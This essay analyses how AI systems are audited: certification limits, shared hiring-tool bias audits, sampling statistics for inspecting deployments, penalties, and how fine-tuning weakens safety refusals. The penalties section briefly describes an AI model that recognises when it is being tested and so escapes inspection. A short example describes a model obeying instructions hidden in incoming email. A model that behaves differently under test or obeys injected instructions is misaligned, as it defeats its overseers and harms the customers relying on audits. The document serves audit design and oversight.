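Thirteen days is too short to test a model thoroughly, and certification doesn't mean that anyone has done so. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* from NABCB, India's accreditation body, requires certifiers to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services. It also notes that an AIMS audit is not a legal compliance audit. Auditors examine samples of evidence and must warn the client that this leaves some uncertainty.

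Auditors may even do the audit without seeing source code or raw data, if the certifier decides it can judge the management system without them. They mainly check whether the organisation has identified its risks, chosen suitable controls and followed its own policies. A company could do all this conscientiously and still sell a medical scribe that gets drug doses wrong. The certificate would give customers some reason to expect the company to investigate complaints about those doses and correct the fault.

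### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City allows employers that use the same automated tool to share one audit of it. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required an annual bias audit of automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor calculates "impact ratios", which compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate.

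The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) clarifies that several employers may rely on one audit if they supply their own past data, where they have any. Under the Rules of the City of New York, an employer may use an audit based on other employers' data only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A new user can therefore start with another employer's audit. The department's *AEDT FAQ* says that employers can rely on an audit for only one year, and by then the new user should have data to contribute to the next one.

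This keeps the cost per employer low, since exporting data is much cheaper than commissioning an audit. But averaging across employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them, it selects 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, which set the tool up differently, it selects 50 men and 20 women. The combined selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, an impact ratio of 0.94. At the tenth employer alone, the ratio is 0.40.

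The auditor could calculate a separate ratio for every employer at little extra cost because it already has the data. But small employers may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, so the combined figure may be the best available for them.

It is hard to say how well the shared audits have worked, because the city has not enforced the law effectively. A review by the New York State Comptroller found problems in how the city handled complaints and inaccuracies in its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that the review found "significant enforcement gaps".

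### Publishing test results

Evaluators could save money by sharing their results as well as their reports. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on overlapping models. If all four ran PaperBench, a paper-replication test, at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000, and three of the runs might add little.

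To avoid repeating an earlier test, the next evaluator needs the instructions, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the record of each attempt as well as the published score, since a different scaffold can produce a different result. The Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for these details, along with software that converts existing records into it. With the full record, a second team could spend its budget on new variations of the test.

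Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, where using each result twice would halve the bill but shortening can already cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more plausible for tests like PaperBench, which evaluators can hardly shorten.

When customers reuse an audit, they also share its mistakes. In the original version of a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face mentions, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Every customer who relied on those scores would have overestimated the agents.

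The same danger applies to a shared audit. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If 1,000 customers rely on that one audit, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the fault. If three teams audit the developer independently, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.1%, and the cost per customer rises from $300 to $900. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real teams use similar methods and would overlook some of the same things. Still, customers can afford some duplication when 1,000 of them share the bill.

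### Which findings carry over

The main objection to sharing an audit is that harm depends on the setting, and an auditor who has visited only the developer can't know how a hospital uses the model. This objection is right about only some of an audit's claims. Asking whether a customer could make a claim false by changing something under its own control can help sort them.

| Claim | What the customer could change | Does the finding carry over? |
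|---|---|---|
| The developer protects the model against theft from its own servers | Nothing | Yes |
| The developer completed its safety tests before release | Nothing | Yes |
| The model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Instructions, filters, fine-tuning | Only with the settings that the auditor tested |
| The model assigns the right diagnosis codes | The mix of patients and the style of the notes | Only if the notes resemble those in the test |
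| The hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates | Applicants, job requirements, passing score | Only with support from the customer's own data |
| Physicians check each note before they approve it | Training, workload, deadlines | No |

Findings about the developer's own conduct apply to all 1,000 customers without further work, at least until the developer changes its practices. Customers would also find these findings the hardest to obtain themselves, because the developer holds the evidence.

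Findings about the model's behaviour usually hold only under certain conditions. An auditor could list these in the shared report, just as a SOC 2 report lists the controls that customers must operate. Each customer would then confirm, for instance, that it uses the tested version, has left the filters on and hasn't fine-tuned the model. If this check costs $500 per customer, 1,000 customers pay $500,000 on top of the $300,000 audit. The total of $800,000 is less than 0.3% of the $300 million that separate audits would cost. The $500 is a guess, and it covers only settings that a customer can look up. Checking whether a hospital's notes resemble the test notes requires a sample of notes and someone qualified to read them.

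Even when an audit finding applies to several customers, its consequences may differ between them. Suppose an auditor finds that a model obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email in 2% of attempted attacks. A customer that uses the model to summarise emails may get a misleading summary, while one that has connected it to a payment system could lose money. Both can rely on the 2% figure if they use the tested settings, but the second also needs somebody to check what limits it has placed on payments.

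## How many deployments must an auditor examine?

No one can tell from a shared report whether a hospital's physicians check the notes they approve, so somebody has to visit hospitals. Whether 100,000 deployments need far more visits than 1,000 depends on what the auditor is trying to find.

### The detection formula

Suppose 1% of deployments break a rule and an auditor picks deployments at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* picks are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. More generally, if a share *p* of deployments is in violation, the chance *C* of finding at least one violation is:

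*C* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Rearranging gives the number of inspections for any chosen *C*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of deployments are in violation, the auditor needs 299 inspections (*n* = 298.1, rounded up) for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

The formula doesn't include the total number of deployments, so the auditor needs 299 inspections whether there are 100,000 deployments or 10 million. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in Denmark as in the United States. The auditor needs more inspections to detect rarer violations or to reach higher confidence.

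| Share in violation | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Small samples are therefore good at finding widespread problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this arithmetic to plan audits inside AI companies, where auditors would question staff about research that AI largely carried out. If staff don't understand 25% of the projects they approve, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of exposing at least one such project. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits per quarter to reach the same chance.

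An auditor who inspects 299 deployments and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all deployments are in violation. Among 10 million deployments, that still allows for almost 100,000 violations. Someone has to decide whether 1% is acceptable before the inspections begin. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that regulators should make this decision, because no engineering calculation can determine what is acceptable. In aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Once the regulator has set a limit, anyone can calculate the sample size in advance.

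### Why 299 is a minimum

An auditor who finds violations needs a larger sample. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in simulation, showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. By the same method, showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 inspections if none finds a violation and about 473 if one does.

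Picking deployments in batches also weakens the evidence. An auditor might save time by choosing 30 software vendors and inspecting ten customers of each, but customers of one vendor tend to share its faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the same problem with test questions that evaluators write from a common template. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each batch and *ρ* measures how alike its members are. With batches of ten and a fairly low *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the auditor would need about 568 inspections to learn as much as from 299 independent ones.

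The formula also assumes that inspectors notice every violation they encounter. If they notice only half, the auditor needs 598 inspections. A visiting inspector may well miss the violation at half the hospitals where physicians approve notes without reading them, because physicians are likely to read more carefully while someone is watching.

### A handful of violators

Sometimes the number of violators matters more than their share of all customers. Suppose ten customers are using a powerful model to prepare cyberattacks, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of catching at least one. The auditor must inspect 258 customers if there are 1,000 in total, about 25,900 if there are 100,000, and about 2.6 million if there are 10 million.

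The sample now grows in proportion to the population, because the same ten violators make up a smaller share of a larger population. If the auditor inspects a fraction *f* of all customers, each violator escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and all ten escape with probability of roughly (1 − *f*)¹⁰. Reducing this to 5% requires an *f* of about 26%, however many customers there are. For the same confidence, the auditor would have to inspect 95% of customers if there were only one violator to find, and 99.5% to catch all ten.

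(With 1,000 customers, ten violators are exactly 1%, yet the answer is 258 and not 299. The auditor never inspects the same customer twice, so every clean inspection makes it slightly likelier that the next will find a violator. This effect is negligible in large populations.)

Random inspection is therefore a poor way to find a few dangerous customers. A developer would do better to run a cheap automated check on every customer and have inspectors examine the ones it flags.

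### Rules that certifiers and car inspectors use

Certifiers of management systems visit a number of sites equal to the square root of the total, while European countries test cars in proportion to the number sold. The table shows both rules applied to AI deployments. The percentages are the chance that a random sample includes at least one violating deployment if 1% of all deployments are in violation.

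| Rule or aim | 1,000 deployments | 100,000 deployments | 10 million deployments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% chance of meeting a 1% violation rate | 258 | 299 | 299 |
| 95% chance of catching any of 10 violators | 258 | about 25,900 | about 2.6 million |
| Square root | 32 (28%) | 317 (96%) | 3,163 (over 99.9%) |
| One in 40,000, at least five | 5 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 250 (92%) |

The square-root rule is weakest when there are few deployments. It reaches 299 inspections only at about 89,000 deployments, and beyond that it requires more than the formula does. The International Accreditation Forum sets no target for the chance of finding a violation. Its rule is a compromise between adequate confidence in the audit and economic feasibility.

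Certifiers can accept a 28% chance because they also check the organisation's own internal audits and choose most of the sites they visit deliberately. Every site must take part in the internal audits, and the certifier visits the central office at least once a year to see whether those audits work. At least a quarter of the sample must be random, which means 11 of the 42 bank branches sampled in the Forum's example. The certifier picks the rest to be as different from one another as possible, taking account of complaints and earlier findings. The sample must be larger if the work is risky or complex.

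Later audits can be smaller. For annual checks, the certifier multiplies the square root of the number of sites by 0.6, which gives 19 of 1,000 sites or 190 of 100,000. At renewal, the factor is 0.8 if the system has worked well, which gives 26 or 253 sites. For 1,000 sites, a first audit and two annual checks take 70 visits in total. If the visits were random and the same 1% of sites stayed in violation throughout, the certifier would have about an even chance of visiting at least one of them.

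When sites differ too much to sample, the certifier must revisit 30% of them for each annual check, which means 300 visits a year for 1,000 sites and 30,000 for 100,000. Unrelated hospitals would probably need closer to this many visits than to the square root of the number of sites.

Setting the sample size from a count also gives people a reason to lower the count. European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* (2021) describes a certifier that merged three small sites into one before taking the square root. This reduced the number of sites from 26 to 24 and the sample from six to five. European Accreditation ruled that certifiers may not do this. An AI vendor could reduce its sample much more, from 32 to 10, by registering its 1,000 customers as 100 regional groups.

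The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) stopped operating on 1 January 2026. Its successor has reissued the square-root rule without substantive change, according to a bulletin from UKAS (2026), a British accreditation body.

A very small sample can work when many units share the same fault, as can happen with cars. Under the vehicle-approval law of the European Union (2024), each country must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2.8 million registrations must therefore do at least 70 tests. If 1% of cars had a fault, scattered randomly across models, 70 random tests would have only about an even chance of finding it. But manufacturers build every car of a given model to the same approved design. If one model made up 5% of new cars and all of them had illegal software, 70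 random tests would have a 97% chance of including one.

AI deployments can have both kinds of fault. If Ambience's coding model handles a certain diagnosis badly, an auditor could see this at any hospital that uses the model, so a few inspections would be enough. If one hospital has never trained its physicians to check the notes, an auditor can learn this only at that hospital.

Europe has a separate scheme for the second kind of fault in cars. Market surveillance tests a limited number of vehicles per model, while periodic roadworthiness inspections cover almost every registered vehicle, according to a European Commission (2025) proposal to revise those inspections. AI regulators could likewise test a few deployments of each product thoroughly and require a short, cheap check of every customer's settings.

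### Deployments that differ

A random sample of all deployments can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 deployments are hiring tools, and that 10% of those discriminate unlawfully. A random sample of 299 deployments would contain about six hiring tools and have only a 45% chance of including a discriminatory one. Inspecting 29 randomly chosen hiring tools would raise that chance to 95%.

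Statisticians call such groups strata. Each stratum needs its own sample, since inspecting email assistants reveals little about hiring tools. To detect a 1% violation rate in each of 20 strata, an auditor needs 20 × 299 = 5,980 inspections. The cost of sampling therefore grows more with the variety of uses than with the number of customers. If a developer signs up another 50,000 email users, the cost barely changes, but expanding into a new field such as lending requires another sample.

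Auditors can limit the cost by accepting a higher violation rate where little is at stake. Here is one possible plan for 100,000 deployments:

| Stratum | Deployments | Aim | Inspections |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Clinical orders, large payments | 500 | Find every violation | 500 |
| Medical notes, hiring, lending | 9,500 | Detect a 1% violation rate | 299 |
| Email drafting, document search | 90,000 | Detect a 5% violation rate | 59 |
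| Total | 100,000 | | 858 |

A simple random sample of 858 deployments would include only about four of the 500 most dangerous. The plan only partly solves this problem of undersampling small groups, because it treats medical notes, hiring and lending as one stratum. Sampling the three separately would add 598 inspections.

An auditor who has sampled unevenly must correct for it when estimating the overall violation rate. Suppose the auditor finds 50 violations among the 500 high-risk deployments and none elsewhere. The best estimate for all 100,000 deployments is 50 divided by 100,000, or 0.05%, whereas dividing by the 858 deployments examined would give 5.8%.

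An auditor who wants only the overall rate does better to sample each stratum in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using answers to exam questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated having people check only 200 of them. When they sampled equal numbers from each group, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they sampled in proportion to group size, the typical error fell to 2.46 points, because equal sampling had used too many checks on small groups.

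Risk-based sampling also depends on assigning each deployment to the right stratum. A customer who describes a hiring tool as "document search" reduces its chance of inspection from about 3% to less than 0.1%. The 59 random inspections in the lowest stratum are partly a check on these descriptions. An auditor who finds a mislabelled hiring tool among them should suspect many more. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to follow warning signs when problems are rare, but to choose some audits at random so that results from different periods remain comparable.

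### Letting early results guide later ones

An experienced inspector who finds something odd at one hospital will usually look next at similar hospitals. This is sensible, but the formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the auditor fixed the sample in advance. An auditor who can stop at any time may also stop when the results suit them. Someone who reruns an ordinary significance test after every observation will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

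*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this, called testing by betting. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the system performs worse than it should. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to make money if the system is good enough. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the system, regardless of which cases the auditor chose or when they stopped testing.

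In the simplest version, suppose the system should succeed in at least 90% of cases in every sizeable group, and the auditor bets $1 on a group where the true rate may be 70%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 3, because failure is three times as likely at the lower success rate (30% versus 10%). Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The auditor may declare a problem once the money reaches $20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. Three failures in a row are enough, since they turn $1 into $27.

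Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a sound conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but adaptive testing is better at proving that a system has a problem than at showing that it has none. If the auditor never thinks to test Spanish-speaking patients, for example, a clean result is no evidence that the system works for them. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's method would eventually find any group the system fails, a guarantee few auditors could give.

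Another adaptive method helps with problems that nobody has thought of yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing random cases until there is good statistical evidence that new kinds of failure have become unlikely. For example, testing continues if every tenth case still reveals a new kind of failure, but can stop if thousands of cases reveal none. Nobody knows the final number of tests in advance, so it is hard to quote a fixed price for the audit.

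### Failures too rare to sample

The detection formula also applies to individual responses from a model. When failures are rare, it reduces to a rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10 million uses therefore takes about 30 million trials without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion.

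A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses would still occur about 100 times in a billion. A single hospital would probably never see it. Cleveland Clinic has recorded a million visits with its scribe, and the chance of even one such failure among them would be about 10%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

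Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to give good evidence about a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without failing. Kaur advises reporting what the test can support, which for an AdvBench run with no failures is a failure rate below about one in 174.

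Even this claim holds only for requests like the ones in the test. Kaur found that requests in two of these test sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. A larger test of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Running 30 million trials may be affordable, depending on the task. The computing would cost $12,000 at 0.04 cents a question, the price Roodman and Bye give for a science exam. It would cost about $55 million at just under $2 a run, as in Kapoor and colleagues' agent tests. Somebody must then judge all the results. If software does this and wrongly flags one in 1,000, people will have 30,000 false alarms to read.

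Automated judges may also save less human work than their accuracy suggests. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to a text exam, and calculated how many answers people would still need to check to correct for the judge's mistakes. The judge reduced that number in only 6 of 56 pairings, even under favourable assumptions. In one pairing the judge was right 84% of the time, yet people would have needed to check four times as many answers as they would without it. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by approving nearly everything, but it will then miss most of the wrong answers.

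Researchers are trying to learn about rare failures from fewer trials. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, watch a model's answers as they form and sample more from those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. Using 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. An error of that size could still mean 100 failures where 10 were predicted, and a billion queries is about 11,000 times larger than the biggest set they predicted.

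Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of requests. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a testing team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean responses to fixed requests, assuming that an unsafe model fails one request in 1,000 and a safe model fails one in 2,000. To know that a team is this good, somebody has to test it on models already known to be unsafe. Kaur found that developers often have such models but almost never report the results of such a test.

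### Wang's "verification tax"

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that better models are harder to audit for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Calibration might matter to hospitals if physicians check only the notes that the model marks as uncertain.

Suppose a model makes errors at a rate *ε* and an auditor has *m* test cases with known answers. Wang proves that when *m* × *ε* is well below 1, no method can detect a calibration error about as large as the error rate. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 cases therefore needs roughly 10,000 test cases before an auditor can detect a calibration error that large. If the auditor tests cases without selecting them and wants precision proportional to the error rate, halving the error rate roughly quadruples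 the number of cases needed. Checking calibration for a group that makes up 5% of the population takes 20 times as many cases, because only one case in 20 concerns someone in that group.

Auditors can recover some of this by choosing which cases to test. In one of Wang's examples, with 10,000 cases, choosing by the model's stated confidence is about five times as efficient.

These theorems don't show that rule violations are equally hard to find. Counting violations, such as wrong drug doses, is easier than measuring calibration because the auditor doesn't need to know how confident the model was. Wang calculates that, on one large exam, differences in calibration between models must be 4.7 times as large as differences in accuracy for an auditor to distinguish them from noise. The proofs also assume that calibration changes smoothly as confidence rises, which may not hold for every model.

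The detection formula produces a similar threshold for violations. If the number of inspections times the violation rate equals 1, the auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and the chance falls quickly below that point. In both cases, a safer product takes more work to check, but for violations the work only doubles when the rate halves.

### Can penalties make up for few inspections?

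Inspections can change behaviour as well as measure it. A customer who cares only about money will follow a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the saving:

chance of inspection × chance that the inspector notices × penalty > saving

Suppose breaking a rule saves a customer $10,000 and inspectors notice every violation at the customers they visit. To deter violations, the penalty must exceed $312,500 if they visit 32 of 1,000 customers, about $3.2 million if they visit 317 of 100,000, and $334 million if they visit 299 of 10 million. A sample large enough to measure the violation rate may be far too small to deter anyone, because each customer's chance of a visit falls as the population grows.

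One solution is to penalise a whole group for a violation by one member. The International Accreditation Forum requires a certifier that finds a major fault at any site to refuse the certificate to the entire organisation until the fault is corrected. The organisation can't avoid this by dropping the site from its application, and the certifier has to inspect more sites until it is satisfied. If ten of the bank's 1,000 branches are bad and the certifier picks branches at random, each branch has only a 3.2% chance of a visit, but the bank has at least a 28% chance of losing its certificate. Head office therefore has a good reason to find the bad branches before the certifier does.

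This could work for a software vendor that controls how its product is set up. It would work less well for a developer whose customers are independent hospitals, since the developer can't make the hospitals' physicians read the notes. Such a developer might stop selling to hospitals.

Penalties can also increase with repeated failures, which makes them easier on honest mistakes. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposed scheme, a company that fails one audit would have to pause any release that depends on the affected work until staff can explain it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The EU's vehicle law combines its small number of national tests with separate checks by the Commission and large fines, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into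 effect* (2020).

Fines are a much weaker deterrent for firms that can't pay them. A five-person company with $500,000 can't lose more than that, however large the fine. With a 0.317% chance of inspection, its expected loss is about $1,600, so the fine won't deter it from any violation that saves more. Fines also have little effect on violations that managers don't know about, although managers may start looking for violations to avoid being fined. New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that fines don't help if nobody collects them.

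Penalties don't deter violations that inspectors can't detect. Volkswagen's software brought the chance of detection in the laboratory, and therefore the expected penalty, close to zero. The EU responded by testing cars in real driving conditions, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested poses the same problem, so inspectors would need evidence from ordinary use.

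A fine also comes after the harm. This may be tolerable for a badly written note, because the hospital can correct the record and pay compensation. But if a customer could use a model to shut down a power grid, the developer should check that customer before granting access, even if there are few such customers and the fine is large.

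## When does a fine-tuned model need its own check?

A customer who passes a developer's checks can still change the model by fine-tuning it. This further training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so an auditor's tests of OpenAI's base model don't cover the model that Ambience built from it.

Nobody could afford to audit every variant in full. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 public variants of just four small open models. Level 1 audits of them all, at $300,000 each, would cost about $810 million. Most variants will therefore have to rely partly on an audit of their base model, and somebody needs a cheap way to identify the ones that can't.

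### What fine-tuning changes

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) ranks the ways of customising a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a customer writes a prompt, adjusts a setting or lets the model look things up in the customer's documents, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning is near the heavy end. It often uses a low-cost method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In the experiments in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), the extra weights came to less than half a percent of the model.

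A small addition to a model can still affect its safety. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Paramkusham cites research suggesting that this teaching mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Further training can thus weaken the refusals and leave the dangerous knowledge intact.

### How much safety is lost

Researchers showed in 2023 that training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. Later experiments have measured the effect more carefully, with mixed results.

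Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general collections of questions and answers. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. When given 440 unsafe requests, the fine-tuned models always complied with substantially more of them than the base model did, but how many more varied. In the most extreme case, the same training recipe produced a model that complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. An auditor should therefore test the model that the customer will use, rather than another trained the same way.

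Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, which suggests that the problem comes from unfamiliar content or formats rather than from the training process itself.

A year later, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reported a less alarming result from the same research group. The group trained four models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each combination. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common after that. After five passes, the two largest models were about as safe as before, one smaller model was safer, and the smallest was less safe on average. A company that stops training early to save money might therefore end up with a less safe model than one that finishes.

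Paramkusham ran 216 experiments with three small models on health, law and finance data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the safety-trained models' compliance with harmful requests by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst combination, a Google model trained on health data. None of the three remedies tested reduced compliance, and one, mixing examples of safe answers into the training data, raised it by a further 9.6 points on average.

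It is hard to predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe, as medical models show. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven broke safety rules less often, and the other seven did not. In the MedGemma family, the small version was worse than its counterpart and the large one was better.

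These experiments mostly used small open models, so the numbers may not hold for frontier models. Even if the average change were near zero, a hospital that uses one variant would still need to know whether that variant got worse.

The measurements can also mislead. Paramkusham's software looked for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, which made one model appear to comply several times as often as it did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, and it began to answer dangerous requests with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with such requests.

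Counting refusals also misses failures that don't involve a harmful request. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example report on a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0% before training. A model shouldn't refuse a patient who asks about chest pain, so only a test designed for medical advice would find this fault.

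### When the modifier becomes responsible

European law has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems built with them. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), whoever modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks of the most powerful models. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵.

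If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. A modifier who exceeds the threshold usually has to document only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

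The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

The threshold applies only to fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the original developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. That fine-tuning may still matter, because *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

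It isn't always obvious who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the developer normally keeps the weights, and the Commission says control of them may be an important factor. OpenAI might therefore count as the modifier of Ambience's model, even though Ambience chose the training data.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the law's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains. The drop in urgent-care advice from 29.0% to 10.8% would be relevant evidence, but the definition sets no numerical threshold, so a lawyer would still have to decide whether the drop was enough.

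A change of use can also matter even if the weights stay the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a system designed for a low-risk purpose and then moved into a high-risk area. This would happen, for example, if an employer started using a writing assistant to rank job applicants.

Providers can avoid a new assessment by describing planned changes in advance, but this is difficult for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that limits how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Firms may also try to avoid meeting the definition, and Yew and colleagues point out that a firm could do so by tuning a model's prompts instead of its weights.

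For the most powerful models, the EU's Code of Practice requires less testing if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed. A variant can be compared with its base model in the same way, which is easier than proving the variant safe from scratch.

### Does computing power measure the right thing?

The one-third rule is easy to apply, because a company can calculate how much computing it will use before training begins. But ordinary fine-tuning uses very little computing. Paramkusham's health data consisted of 9,502 examples of at most 512 tokens each, used three times, or about 15 million tokens. TinyLlama, one of the models in the experiments, was originally trained on 3 trillion tokens. If each token takes about the same computing, the health training would have to be almost 70,000 times larger to reach a third of the original. Yet the same data produced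 the 10.3-point rise in the Google model.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above it, but these studies suggest that the same is true of much smaller modifications.

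Modest further training can substantially change what a powerful model can do, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. A company can also train a model on a stronger model's answers and leave the stronger model's cost out of its count. Casper and colleagues would close this loophole by counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, apart from free public resources.

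Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour directly. One method scores the original model and the fine-tuned variant on several broad abilities, then adds up the absolute differences to get a distance between them. If the variant gains 0.5 points on one ability and loses 0.3 on another, the distance is 0.8. A regulator could treat the variant as a new model once the distance exceeds some limit. The distance wouldn't reveal that a model had kept all its abilities but become more willing to help criminals, which is the change that most of the fine-tuning experiments looked for. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies.

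Their other method compares individual answers. Suppose a base model and its variant each get 80% of a test's questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually match on 84%, a simple measure of similarity is:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 1 would mean that the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, and 0 that they are no more alike than two unrelated models. Here the variant has changed a good deal even though its overall score is the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a refinement that also considers which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. The result depends heavily on which questions are used, so the test would need to include some from the field where the customer will use the model.

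Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with a structured assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They also want the developer to test the base model in general use and the modifier to test the variant in its actual setting. An investigator with access to both models can give them the same request to see whether a fault came from the original or from the fine-tuning.

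Computing power is a poor way to decide which variants to test, though it is probably a reasonable way to decide who must write documentation for a regulator.

### Regulating model families

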